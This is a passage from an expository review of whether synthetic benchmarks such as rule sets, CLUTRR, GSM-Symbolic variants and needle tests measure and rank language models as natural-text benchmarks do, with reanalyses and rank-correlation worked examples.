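| Reworded, natural wording also in training | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

The model averaged 66.6% on the reworded problems when its training included no natural wording. A second model averaged 98.8% after training that included other crowdworkers' rewordings, but none of those in the test.

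The loss begins at depth 0, where the model only has to find a stated fact, so part of it must come from reading. Scores on true-or-false questions can fall far below 50% because a model that misses one link concludes that a provable statement doesn't follow, which is always the wrong answer. Reading errors at the depth-0 rate would not account for the whole decline. A depth-4 proof needs at least five sentences, and a model that read each one correctly 85.8% of the time would read all five correctly about 47% of the time (0.858⁵), well above the observed 25%. Reworded rules may be harder to read than reworded facts, and a rule with two conditions needs more than one fact.

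Some rewordings also changed the problem. Feeling blue is a mood, but the answer key treats it as the same property as having blue eyes. Another worker wrote that Charlie has green teeth, where the stored fact is that Charlie is green, which a careful reader would not conclude from the rewording. Training on rewordings therefore taught the second model the answer key's conventions as well as more varied English, and the rise from 66.6% to 98.8% reflects both. It is impossible to count which answers changed, because the reworded rule sets were new combinations of facts and rules, and the test had no generated versions of them for comparison.

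Clark and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on handwritten rule sets. One is a logic puzzle about which birds can fly, and four describe electrical circuits. The model trained on the deepest proofs scored 97.5% and 100% on two versions of the bird puzzle and between 77% and 98% on the circuits. These scores are less impressive given that a model trained only to look up stated facts got 80% on the birds and 92% on the largest circuit set, where the model trained on deep proofs got 77%. The handwritten rules also used the same restricted English as the training data ("If someone is an ostrich then they are a bird"), so they tested new vocabulary and rules more than natural wording.

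Rewording by hand is expensive. *AbductionRules* (2022) notes that the expense kept Clark and colleagues' reworded set much smaller than the generated one. It describes a compromise called PARARULE Plus, in which a program rephrases the rules using a larger set of templates.

### Family stories in two wordings

Unlike the rule sets, CLUTRR, the benchmark of family stories, had natural wording in its training data from the start. In a typical story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, who takes his own son Jim to a baseball game. The solver has to name the relation between Brett and Jim, which the story doesn't state.

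Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 paraphrases of sets of one to three facts, about 19 for each set, and joined them to make longer stories. They built the test stories from the 20% of paraphrases they had kept out of training. They also trained the same networks on stories in simple bAbI-style templates. For comparison, they gave a graph network the family relations directly instead of text. The table gives each method's average over twelve combinations of training and test conditions, which differ in their distractors.

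| Average accuracy (%) | Crowdworkers' wording | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 47 | 83 |
| Relation network | 52 | 83 |
| MAC | 53 | 84 |
| BERT | 23 | 58 |
| BERT with an LSTM | 43 | 60 |
| Graph network (no text) | 82 | 82 |

The graph network scores the same in both columns because the underlying family problems are the same. The text-reading networks lost between 17 and 36 points with the crowdworkers' wording, so the loss must come from the language. Three of the five scored slightly higher than the graph network when the wording came from templates.

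In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues built the training and test stories from the same fifth of the paraphrases. The text-based models then did about as well as the graph network, even though the test still included new combinations of family rules. This suggests that unfamiliar phrasing was the main obstacle, but the experiment also reduced the variety of phrasings the models had to learn.

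Apart from the two versions of BERT, the methods scored here started with little or no knowledge of English. The stories were solvable, since trained annotators with unlimited time got every sampled one right. Among crowdworkers with a time limit, accuracy fell from 85% on stories with two facts to 41% on stories with six.

*PBEBench* (2025) tested a range of newer open models on CLUTRR and found that they did poorly, with reasoning models only slightly better than the others. It suggests that distractors and a lack of training on the task are likely causes. The test included no template version for comparison, so it does not show how much of the difficulty came from the wording. However, GPT-3 rarely made mistakes when Yang and colleagues used it to parse such stories.

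### Abstract problems and familiar subjects

Researchers can also put a logic problem into natural language by giving it a subject. Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disentangling Logic*, building the ContextHub benchmark from 256 logic problems at four levels of difficulty. In the abstract version of each problem, random strings of letters stand for the statements. For the other versions, Claude 3 Opus replaced the strings with statements from eleven subject areas, such as geography, technology and religion. Here is one of the easiest problems, with the geography version slightly shortened.

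| | Abstract | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | (vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz | If an area experienced uplift or powerful erosion, it features tall, steep mountains |
| Fact | ybyz is false | The area does not have tall, steep mountains |
| Question | What is the value of caunc? | Can it be determined if powerful erosion shaped the land? |

The answer to both is that the statement in question is false. If there had been erosion, there would be mountains.

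Larger models did better on the abstract versions than on the matching versions with a subject. The smallest models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, showed a smaller difference or did better with a subject. Mathematics and philosophy were the hardest areas, and questions about people were the easiest. Text length had little or no correlation with performance. Hua and colleagues conclude that abstract problems alone do not fully measure a model's reasoning ability.

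But their comparison changes more than the wording. Erosion also wears mountains down, so a reader who knows some geology may hesitate to rule it out just because an area is flat. The question also changes to whether something can be determined, so a model can sensibly answer "yes" without saying whether the erosion happened. And the abstract version is a formula, which a model may handle well because it has seen so much code and mathematics. Any of these differences could lower a strong model's score on the geography version, even if the model reads English perfectly.

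### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists have known for decades that people judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, a type of *content effect*. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, since things other than flowers can also need water, but many people accept it because they know that roses are flowers.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three tasks. On simple inferences between two sentences, content made little difference. On syllogisms like the one about roses, believable conclusions biased both people and models. On the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule, both did better when the rule was realistic. In the classic abstract version, the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that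 a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, but many people pick A and 4. In a familiar realistic version, the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults, and people find it much easier to see that they should check the beer drinker and the child.

Average accuracy can hide some changes, such as content effects. Suppose a model judges 80% of neutral syllogisms correctly, and a believable conclusion makes it 15 percentage points more likely to answer "valid". Its accuracy rises to 95% on valid arguments and falls to 65% on invalid ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 80%.

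*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later studies that found the same bias towards plausible conclusions in multiple-choice syllogisms and in several rules of propositional logic. *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?* (2024) found that replacing words in the text could disrupt models' answers, and concluded that models do not truly understand logical rules. Its experiments also changed the meaning of logical terms, but those results do not show the effect of wording, because changing the meaning creates a different problem.

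The best models of 2025 largely ignored believability when judging syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and scored their answers against both validity and believability. Six models scored above 95% on validity. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to chance on believability, 47 points below its validity score. A model that judges validity correctly should score near chance on believability when the two are unrelated, though the paper describes such gaps as difficulty with judging plausibility. Llama 3.2 3B's answers, however, matched believability 14.5 points more often than validity, so it probably relied on what sounded true.

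Everyday wording can make it unclear which answer is right. If a parent says, "If you finish your homework, you can watch television," most children will conclude that without homework there is no television. That conclusion does not follow in standard logic, and few people would defend the same inference from "if P then Q". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) calls cases where formal validity and everyday acceptability differ *gap cases*, and tests whether reasoning models follow the everyday pattern. A matched pair that includes a gap case needs two answer keys, or an instruction about which standard to use.

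### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

The most widely discussed study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems, into templates. It generated 50 variants of each by changing names, numbers or both, and tested 25 models. Changing only the names left scores close to the originals. Changing the numbers lowered them more, and adding clauses that required extra steps lowered them further. Only changing the names counts as a matched rewording, since new numbers require a new calculation.

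Accuracy fell most when a single irrelevant clause was added to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Giving models eight worked examples of the same question without the clause did not generally help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

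Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants with changed numbers than on the originals, and one did significantly better. The spread of scores across the 50 sets of variants was also no larger than chance would produce, since a model that answers 75% of questions correctly will vary by about 4 points from one set of 100 to the next by chance alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken that spread as a sign of fragility.

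Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that one published template used larger numbers than the original question. The original had 62 toys, while the variants had between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right in 82% of these variants, compared with 87% if the numbers were in the original range. That 5-point difference is almost as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points.

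Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for which variants come from the same question. Eight models showed a significant change. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The remaining failures probably had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them.

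Neither reanalysis rules out a drop in the other models. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they compared the largest model from each of seven families as a group.

Under the same statistical tests, every model still did significantly worse when a supposedly irrelevant clause was added to the question. The dispute is over whether a reader would take the clause as irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original questions with irrelevant clauses were never public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the new clauses as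 truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In one of the rejected clauses, some three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plainly could change the total. Other clauses, such as one giving a price from the previous month, have a less obvious effect on the answer. The post argues that it is reasonable for models to treat a fact in a question as being there for a reason. On this view, the added clause changes the problem, so the drop isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

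The argument is plausible, but it depends on the filter. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while a second model, Claude Opus, kept 36%, and their agreement was low. A language model might also call a clause ambiguous because the model itself would be likely to use it, in which case the filter removes the questions that models get wrong. The drop was near zero with either filter, which shows that these models can ignore some irrelevant numbers, but not that the rejected clauses would mislead people too. Giving the kiwi problem and others like it to human readers would test this.

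The extra length is unlikely to be the cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that padding questions with harmless text lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The paper also uses a better control for the irrelevant clause, a sentence of the same length that includes the same number only as description. Any remaining difference in accuracy between the two versions must come from how the model interprets the clause.

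### Newer models and stranger rewordings

Recent tests of reasoning models often change the text in ways that no ordinary writer would. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. All models handled word substitutions fairly well. The open models did worst with distorted syntax and text laid out as a visual pattern, where some scored 0%. The large average losses are therefore weak evidence that models struggle with natural wording.

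*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) comes closer to testing the same problem in different wordings. It tested seven reasoning models on logical formulas, each written in six template wordings. A model that judged a formula satisfiable also had to give values that make it true, so guessing "satisfiable" was not enough. The main results are averages over ten formulas and all six wordings, so they don't show how often a model solved a formula in one wording but failed in another. The design would allow that count, but it would compare only template wordings.

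### Hard to read, or answered from knowledge

A model may score differently on two wordings of the same problem because natural sentences are harder to parse, or because they bring in real-world knowledge that changes the model's answer. Parsing difficulty should cause errors even when the model only has to find a stated fact, whether or not the answer is believable. Real-world knowledge should instead bias errors towards answers that are true or plausible in the real world.

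Most studies change both the style and the subject matter of the sentences. An experimenter can separate their effects by writing each rule in four versions.

| | Invented subject | Familiar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Template wording | If something is a dax, then it is blick. | If something is a dog, then it is loyal. |
| Natural wording | You won't find a dax that isn't blick. | You won't find a dog that isn't loyal. |

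The rows differ only in wording and the columns only in subject. ContextHub has versions that roughly match the top left and bottom right cells, which differ in both wording and subject, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

For the models of 2019 and 2020, the evidence favours parsing as the explanation for the errors. RoBERTa made mistakes even at depth 0, and the networks tested on CLUTRR lost accuracy even though the names in the stories were arbitrary and the family relations followed the usual rules. For syllogisms, prior knowledge is the better explanation, since the sentences are simple and the errors depend on whether the conclusion is believable. Strong recent models seem to have much less trouble with both parsing and prior knowledge, at least on short problems. They can handle substituted words and judge validity regardless of believability.

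Natural wording can also make a problem easier. When Clark and colleagues replaced every word in their generated problems with a random one, RoBERTa scored 83% after training, compared with 99% on the English version. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) gave the same puzzles fifteen sets of names. Misleading names caused large drops in accuracy, though reasoning models did much better with them than base models. McPheat and colleagues likewise found that invented direction words lowered accuracy. Familiar words help in these experiments because a model has already learned how they are used. With realistic Wason rules, knowledge of the situation can also point to the answer. A benchmark in bare symbols may therefore underestimate how well a model handles the same logic in ordinary language.

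### A paraphrase keeps the shape of the generated problem

The experiment works only if crowdworkers reword a generated problem without changing its content. Clark and colleagues' software rejected any rewording that omitted an attribute or added one. Sinha and colleagues told workers to mention every fact and not to reveal the answer. The resulting texts contain every needed fact and nothing that contradicts those facts, and each question has exactly one answer. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that their test covers paraphrases, not arbitrary natural language.

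A program can vary its wording even less than a crowdworker can. *GSM-Infinite* (2025), which presents a generator of long maths problems, lists the lack of linguistic variety as a key limitation of synthetic benchmarks. It reports that the many ways natural language can state a quantity or relate two quantities are extremely difficult to program without a language model.

Text written for another purpose is much less orderly than a CLUTRR story. An obituary may mention a woman's grandchildren without saying whose children they are, name her brother twice, and call a family friend "Uncle Ray". A model could solve every CLUTRR story in any wording and still get this family wrong. To test that, an experimenter could reverse the usual procedure by starting with real obituaries as the natural version, asking annotators to list the family relations each one states, and putting those relations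 into template sentences. The drawback is that annotators may disagree about whether Ray is a relative, whereas a generated story comes with a record of the correct relations.

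## Whether synthetic and natural benchmarks rank methods alike

A developer choosing between two network designs needs to know only which would do better on natural text, not how well each would do. A synthetic benchmark can show this if it has high concurrence with natural benchmarks, meaning that it ranks methods in much the same order.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Liu and colleagues write the concurrence of two benchmarks B₁ and B₂ as

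CONCUR(B₁, B₂; A, EVAL) = CORR(P₁, P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the methods' scores on the two benchmarks, A is the set of methods, EVAL is the scoring rule and CORR is a correlation coefficient. Because A is part of the definition, two benchmarks can agree on one set of methods and disagree on another.

If C pairs of methods are in the same order on both benchmarks and D pairs are in opposite orders, then Kendall's τ for n methods is

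τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Here are invented scores for four methods.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural benchmark | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |
| Synthetic benchmark | 60 | 50 | 90 | 99 |

Four methods form six pairs. Only W and X change places, so five pairs keep their order (C = 5), one is reversed (D = 1), and τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With four methods, a single reversal therefore puts τ below 0.8, Liu and colleagues' threshold for high concurrence. Twenty methods form 190 pairs, and τ stays above 0.8 with as many as 18 reversals. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so at τ = 0.8 the two benchmarks rank 90% of pairs in the same order.

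Other coefficients can give higher values for the same scores. In this example, Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the ranks, is 0.80, and Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, is 0.86. Researchers have used all three to compare benchmarks, so a reported 0.86 may reflect weaker agreement than it seems to.

### Twenty methods on 32 benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested 20 question-answering methods from 2016 to 2020. Ten of them started from language models, such as BERT, that were already trained on large amounts of text. They trained every method on each of 32 benchmarks with six settings, for a total of 3,840 training runs.

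Six of the benchmarks consist of passages and questions written by people. Across the 15 pairs of these benchmarks, τ ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 and exceeded 0.8 in ten. SQuAD's questions mostly concern who did what to whom, while HotpotQA's require combining facts and DROP's require reasoning with numbers. SQuAD nevertheless had a τ of 0.92 with HotpotQA and 0.77 with DROP.

Part of this agreement comes from the large gap between methods with and without pre-training. On SQuAD, the weakest pre-trained method scored 81.5% and the best method without pre-training scored 73.0%. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 100 contain one method from each group. A benchmark that ranked every pre-trained method above all the others, but ordered the methods within each group at random, would therefore have an expected τ of 100/190, or 0.53. The actual values are well above that, and Liu and colleagues also found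 high agreement within each group. DROP agrees less, partly because the smaller version of BERT did worse on it than eight of the ten methods without pre-training.

bAbI, the suite of generated stories, had low concurrence with the human-written benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used the eleven bAbI tasks in which the answer is a word in the story. With 900 training questions per task, methods tended to score either near 100% or near chance, and with 9,000 almost all of them were close to perfect on almost every task. The small training sets are not a sufficient explanation, because SQuAD cut down to 1,000 training questions still had a τ of 0.77 with the full version. The bAbI tasks evidently did not reverse the order of the methods so much as fail to produce one. Their low concurrence is therefore weak evidence about whether the skills they test matter for natural text.

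Benchmarks with generated questions can rank methods much as SQuAD does. Liu and colleagues also used benchmarks in which a program removes a word from a human-written text and the method has to find it, and these had a τ of 0.79 to 0.88 with SQuAD. One method, DocumentReader, did unusually badly on the benchmark made from CNN news stories, where numbered markers replace the names. Its original software treated all the markers as the same unknown word, so it could not distinguish the possible answers. It remained an outlier after Liu and colleagues fixed this, and they suspect that other parts of its design also suited SQuAD in particular.

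### Agreement without natural sentences

Having found that bAbI did not agree with SQuAD, Liu and colleagues looked for the simplest synthetic benchmark that would. Their first attempt, FuzzySyntheticQA, has passages of 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 68,429. To make a question, a program

1. picks a word from the passage as the answer,
2. copies up to ten of the words around it, leaving a blank for the answer,
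3. replaces some of the copied words with related ones,
4. shuffles words over short distances and drops about a fifth of them.

The method has to find the place in the passage that resembles the damaged copy. This requires no grammar or inference, yet the benchmark ranked methods without pre-training much as SQuAD did. Its ranking of pre-trained methods did not match SQuAD's, because pre-training gave no advantage on it. The mismatch remained when real Wikipedia passages replaced the random words, with a τ of −0.19 for the pre-trained methods.

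The second benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples such as (Mae Jemison, employer, NASA). A program selects 50 connected triples and prints them one after another, choosing at random among the names that Wikidata lists for each item. A printed triple might read "Mae Jemison birthplace The River City", where the last three words are another name for Decatur. A question leaves out one part of a triple. It may also reverse the relation, from "employer" to "employee", or replace an item with its category, so that "NASA" becomes "space agency". This benchmark agreed closely with SQuAD for both groups of methods. When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names, every method scored almost perfectly.

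They concluded that a synthetic benchmark ranks methods as human-written ones do when it requires abilities that also matter there, such as recognising different wordings of the same thing. Natural-looking text is neither necessary nor enough for this. They hypothesised that knowledge of categories and reversed relations explains the pre-trained methods' results, but did not test this separately.

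This agreement is useful for choosing a method but is weak evidence of what a benchmark measures. Matching words is also a shortcut on SQuAD, and FuzzySyntheticQA may rank methods similarly because both benchmarks reward that shortcut. Liu and colleagues designed the two benchmarks after seeing how the 20 methods did elsewhere, so the agreement may not extend to other methods. All 20 are learning methods rather than finished models, and all date from before 2021.

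### Benchmarks meant to test the same ability

If shared demands make benchmarks agree, those designed to test the same ability should rank methods similarly. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this for compositional generalization, the ability to use familiar words and rules in new combinations. They trained six methods on four datasets, two of them synthetic. In SCAN, models turn commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into lists of actions, and in COGS they turn English sentences into logical statements. In the other two, GeoQuery and Spider, they turn questions written by people into database queries.

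Each dataset has several *splits*, or ways of dividing it into training and test items. For example, one split might put short items in the training set and long ones in the test set. The 18 splits form 153 pairs, only ten of which had a τ of at least 0.7.

| Kind of pair | Average τ | Approximate share of methods in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and natural | 0.54 | 77% |
| Synthetic and synthetic | 0.22 | 61% |
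| Synthetic and natural | 0.19 | 60% |

Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8 because even repeated training runs on the same split had an average τ of 0.76. That average is a practical upper limit on how well two different splits could agree.

The two synthetic datasets agreed with each other barely more than with the natural ones, so the difference between synthetic and natural text cannot fully explain the disagreement. The choice of dataset mattered more than the type of generalization. Even when all four datasets tested longer items than those in training, their average τ was only 0.16. Changing just the vocabulary also changed the ranking. Sun and colleagues replaced some words with meaningless strings, keeping each problem's structure, and found a τ of between 0.23 and 0.69 with the original split. Only the pre-trained methods lost much of their accuracy on the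 altered versions.

Sun and colleagues considered whether very easy or very hard splits caused the disagreement, as on bAbI. They found almost no correlation (r = 0.03) between the average accuracy on two splits and their concurrence. But an average can hide how hard a split is for most methods. On the SCAN split that tests new uses of the word "jump", five of the six methods scored between 0% and 0.4%, so their order is mostly chance. The mean accuracy was still 16% because the sixth method, T5, scored 95%. Splits like this one may account for some of the low concurrence values.

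### Architectures chosen on synthetic tasks

A natural benchmark can also be too noisy to rank methods reliably. Suppose that the scores from two repeated runs of the same methods correlate at ρ₁ on one benchmark and at ρ₂ on the other. Random error then reduces a true correlation r between the benchmarks to about

r × √(ρ₁ρ₂).

With ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.4, even perfect agreement would look like a correlation of 0.6.

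Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that academic comparisons of network architectures often cannot rank designs reliably. A typical study trains models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. At that scale, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can shift accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, while the reported gain from a new design may be only 2 points. The models also do no better than guessing on simple two-hop questions, so their scores on those questions cannot show which architecture reasons better.

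Allen-Zhu therefore compared small models, mostly with fewer than 100 million parameters, by training them on five synthetic tasks. In one task, Depo, each item in a set has a defined successor, and the model must name the item k steps after a given one without writing down the steps in between. The other four tasks cover branching dependencies, stored facts about invented people, arithmetic, and the nested structure of language.

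These experiments led to *Canon layers*, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. If hₜ is the vector for token t inside the network, the layer computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and the network learns the weights w. On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers let Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, reason two to four times as deeply. They also brought GLA, a simple *linear* model, up to the level of more elaborate linear models such as GDN and Mamba2. Linear models compress the text they have read into a memory of fixed size, whereas Transformers keep every token available.

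A second paper with the same main title (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tested these results at a larger scale, training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of natural text. One run at the largest size cost about $100,000. Runs on the synthetic tasks cost 100 to 1,000 times less than runs on natural text. The table shows the models trained on 1 trillion tokens. GLA5 and GDN2 are improved versions of GLA and GDN.

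| Accuracy (%) | Knowledge and common sense, 1.3B | 3B | 8B | Questions about a given passage, 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 | 62.3 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 64.7 |
| Transformer with Canon | 58.9 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 | 63.0 | 67.6 | 52.5 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
| GLA5 with Canon | 59.7 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 61.7 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 | 63.7 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
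| GDN2 with Canon | 59.4 | 64.2 | 68.2 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 61.4 |
| Mamba2 with Canon | 58.1 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 60.4 |

Two predictions from the synthetic tasks held. Canon layers improved Transformers at every size, and on the knowledge benchmarks the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. GLA5 caught up with GDN2 once both had Canon layers.

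Transformers also reasoned over a text better than linear models on the synthetic tasks. Whether this advantage holds in natural language depends on the benchmark. GLA5 and GDN2 with Canon layers outperformed both Transformers on the knowledge benchmarks, but both Transformers outperformed every linear model on questions about a passage. For the eight models with 8 billion parameters, τ between the two natural measures is only 0.18, so no synthetic benchmark could agree closely with both.

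Allen-Zhu compared Transformers and linear models on a templated test that gives five people's birth years and asks for one of them. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in, the Transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, while the Transformers of that size scored over 97%. The linear models had still scored well on the knowledge benchmarks, probably because those benchmarks mainly test what a model remembers from training.

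In a two-hop version, the model reads three people's birth years and is told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the two largest Transformers reached about 50%. These models had not gone through the later training stages that teach reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. But the scores show why training on natural text, even at $100,000 a run, may not reveal which architecture would learn a skill better from suitable examples.

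The synthetic tasks predicted the direction of the main effects much better than their size. A two- to fourfold increase in reasoning depth on those tasks corresponded to a gain of about one point on the knowledge benchmarks. Canon layers helped GDN least among the linear models in the synthetic experiments, but helped Mamba2 least overall in the large runs. They also never hurt performance in the synthetic experiments, yet in the large runs they lowered Mamba2's score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, from 45.4% to 43.1% at 1.3 billion parameters. The comparison isn't exact, because the later study used modified versions of the linear models.

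The evidence is also limited because the same researcher developed the synthetic tasks and the Canon layers and ran both sets of experiments. The large runs tested designs that had done well on the synthetic tasks, so they cannot show how often a design that works well on natural text would do poorly on those tasks.

### Synthetic recall and work with long documents

Researchers can compare rankings of finished models in the same way. In a popular synthetic test for long texts, a sentence, the "needle", is hidden in a large amount of unrelated text, and the model must retrieve it. HELMET, a 2025 benchmark, includes synthetic recall as only one of several categories, alongside others such as summarising, answering questions about long documents, and answering from retrieved passages. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) chose HELMET for the main tests in *CoPE* because they consider it more realistic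 than purely synthetic collections such as RULER.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B that differ in how they represent each token's position. The standard method, RoPE, rotates parts of the token vectors at different speeds. HardClip removes the slowest rotations, and CoPE, Li and colleagues' own method, fades them out gradually. All three versions were trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

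| Score | RoPE, 32k tokens | HardClip | CoPE | RoPE, 128k tokens | HardClip | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, one needle | 98.7 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 94.0 |
| RULER, several keys | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| HELMET, synthetic recall | 98.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| HELMET, retrieved passages | 66.7 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| HELMET, long documents | 8.5 | 10.2 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
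| HELMET, summaries | 21.8 | 18.6 | 32.8 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 27.9 |

At 32,000 tokens, all three versions were nearly perfect on the synthetic tests, but CoPE was far ahead at summarising and answering questions about long documents. Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are poor proxies for real-world performance. They criticise tests that are too easy, as well as a test from another collection, InfiniteBench, on which all versions scored about the same whatever the length of the text. Each version's scores on this test were identical at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, so the texts may have been too short to fill the longer window.

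Their case is strongest for the shorter texts. At 128,000 tokens, the synthetic tests do distinguish the versions, and HardClip scores highest on two of them, followed by CoPE and then RoPE. The order is the same on questions about retrieved passages. This would fit Liu and colleagues' explanation, since both kinds of test require finding relevant text. But with only three versions, two unrelated benchmarks would produce the same order one time in six. Li and colleagues did not calculate a rank correlation, and their data are too limited to make one informative.

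Needle tests may be easy because the hidden sentence stands out. Allen-Zhu gave the 24 models with 1 trillion training tokens a needle test in which the hidden sentence states the "special magic number" for some word. When the text was 500 tokens long, they all scored between 99.4% and 100%. At that length, the same models already differed in their scores on the birth-year test, which is just as artificial but uses facts that blend in with encyclopedia text.

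### Questions written by a language model

Companies that build retrieval systems often lack human-written questions to test them with. These systems search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from the results. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) examined whether questions and answers written by GPT-4o could replace human-written ones. GPT-4o's questions raise the same issue as strictly synthetic ones, whose answers a program computes from a known world. The study used four document collections, each with about 100 human-written questions and 100 generated ones.

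One experiment compared four systems that used the same language model but different search settings. Three received at most one, five or ten document chunks, and the fourth received at most ten that met a minimum standard of relevance. The systems ranked mostly alike on generated and human questions. Average τ across the collections was 0.84 for a measure of overlap between short word sequences in the system's answer and the reference answer, and 0.67 for each of two other measures. But it was only 0.08 for a measure of how well the search ranked relevant chunks. The top chunk usually contained everything needed to answer a generated question, whereas human questions often required more.

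In the other experiment, the search settings stayed the same and the language model changed. The rankings now often disagreed, and some values of τ were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were more specific than most of the human ones and may have favoured answers in GPT-4o's style. Style would matter less when every system uses the same language model.

Each comparison included only four or five systems, and van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. Two benchmarks would rank four systems in the same order by chance one time in 24. The search settings were also easy to rank, since retrieving more chunks usually led to better answers. A company could reasonably use generated questions to decide how many chunks to retrieve, but they are weak evidence for choosing a language model.

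### Strong agreement on code and video

Agreement was much stronger in *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), which tests whether models can find discrepancies between a scientific paper and its code. For example, a paper may describe one way of normalising data while the code uses another. The benchmark contains 92 real discrepancies reported by people and 543 synthetic ones that GPT-5 created by editing the code of real projects. Across 22 models, the share of real discrepancies a model found correlated with the share of synthetic ones it found (r = 0.94).

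The synthetic and natural items here are much more alike than bAbI and a news article, because people wrote the papers and almost all the code in both, and only the planted mistake in each synthetic item is artificial. The result supports adding controlled errors to natural material, but it doesn't show that a fully generated world would rank models equally well.

Both sets are also graded the same way. A model lists the discrepancies it suspects, and another model checks whether the known one is on the list. A longer list gives more chances of a match, which may be why GPT-5 Mini, which listed 5.3 per paper, slightly outperformed GPT-5, which listed 4.6. Longer lists can raise a model's score on both sets and so strengthen the correlation. GPT-5 did disproportionately well on the discrepancies it had created, and r rises to 0.98 without the GPT-5 family. Small differences between leading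 models remain uncertain, since a score of 47% on 92 items has a standard error of about 5 points.

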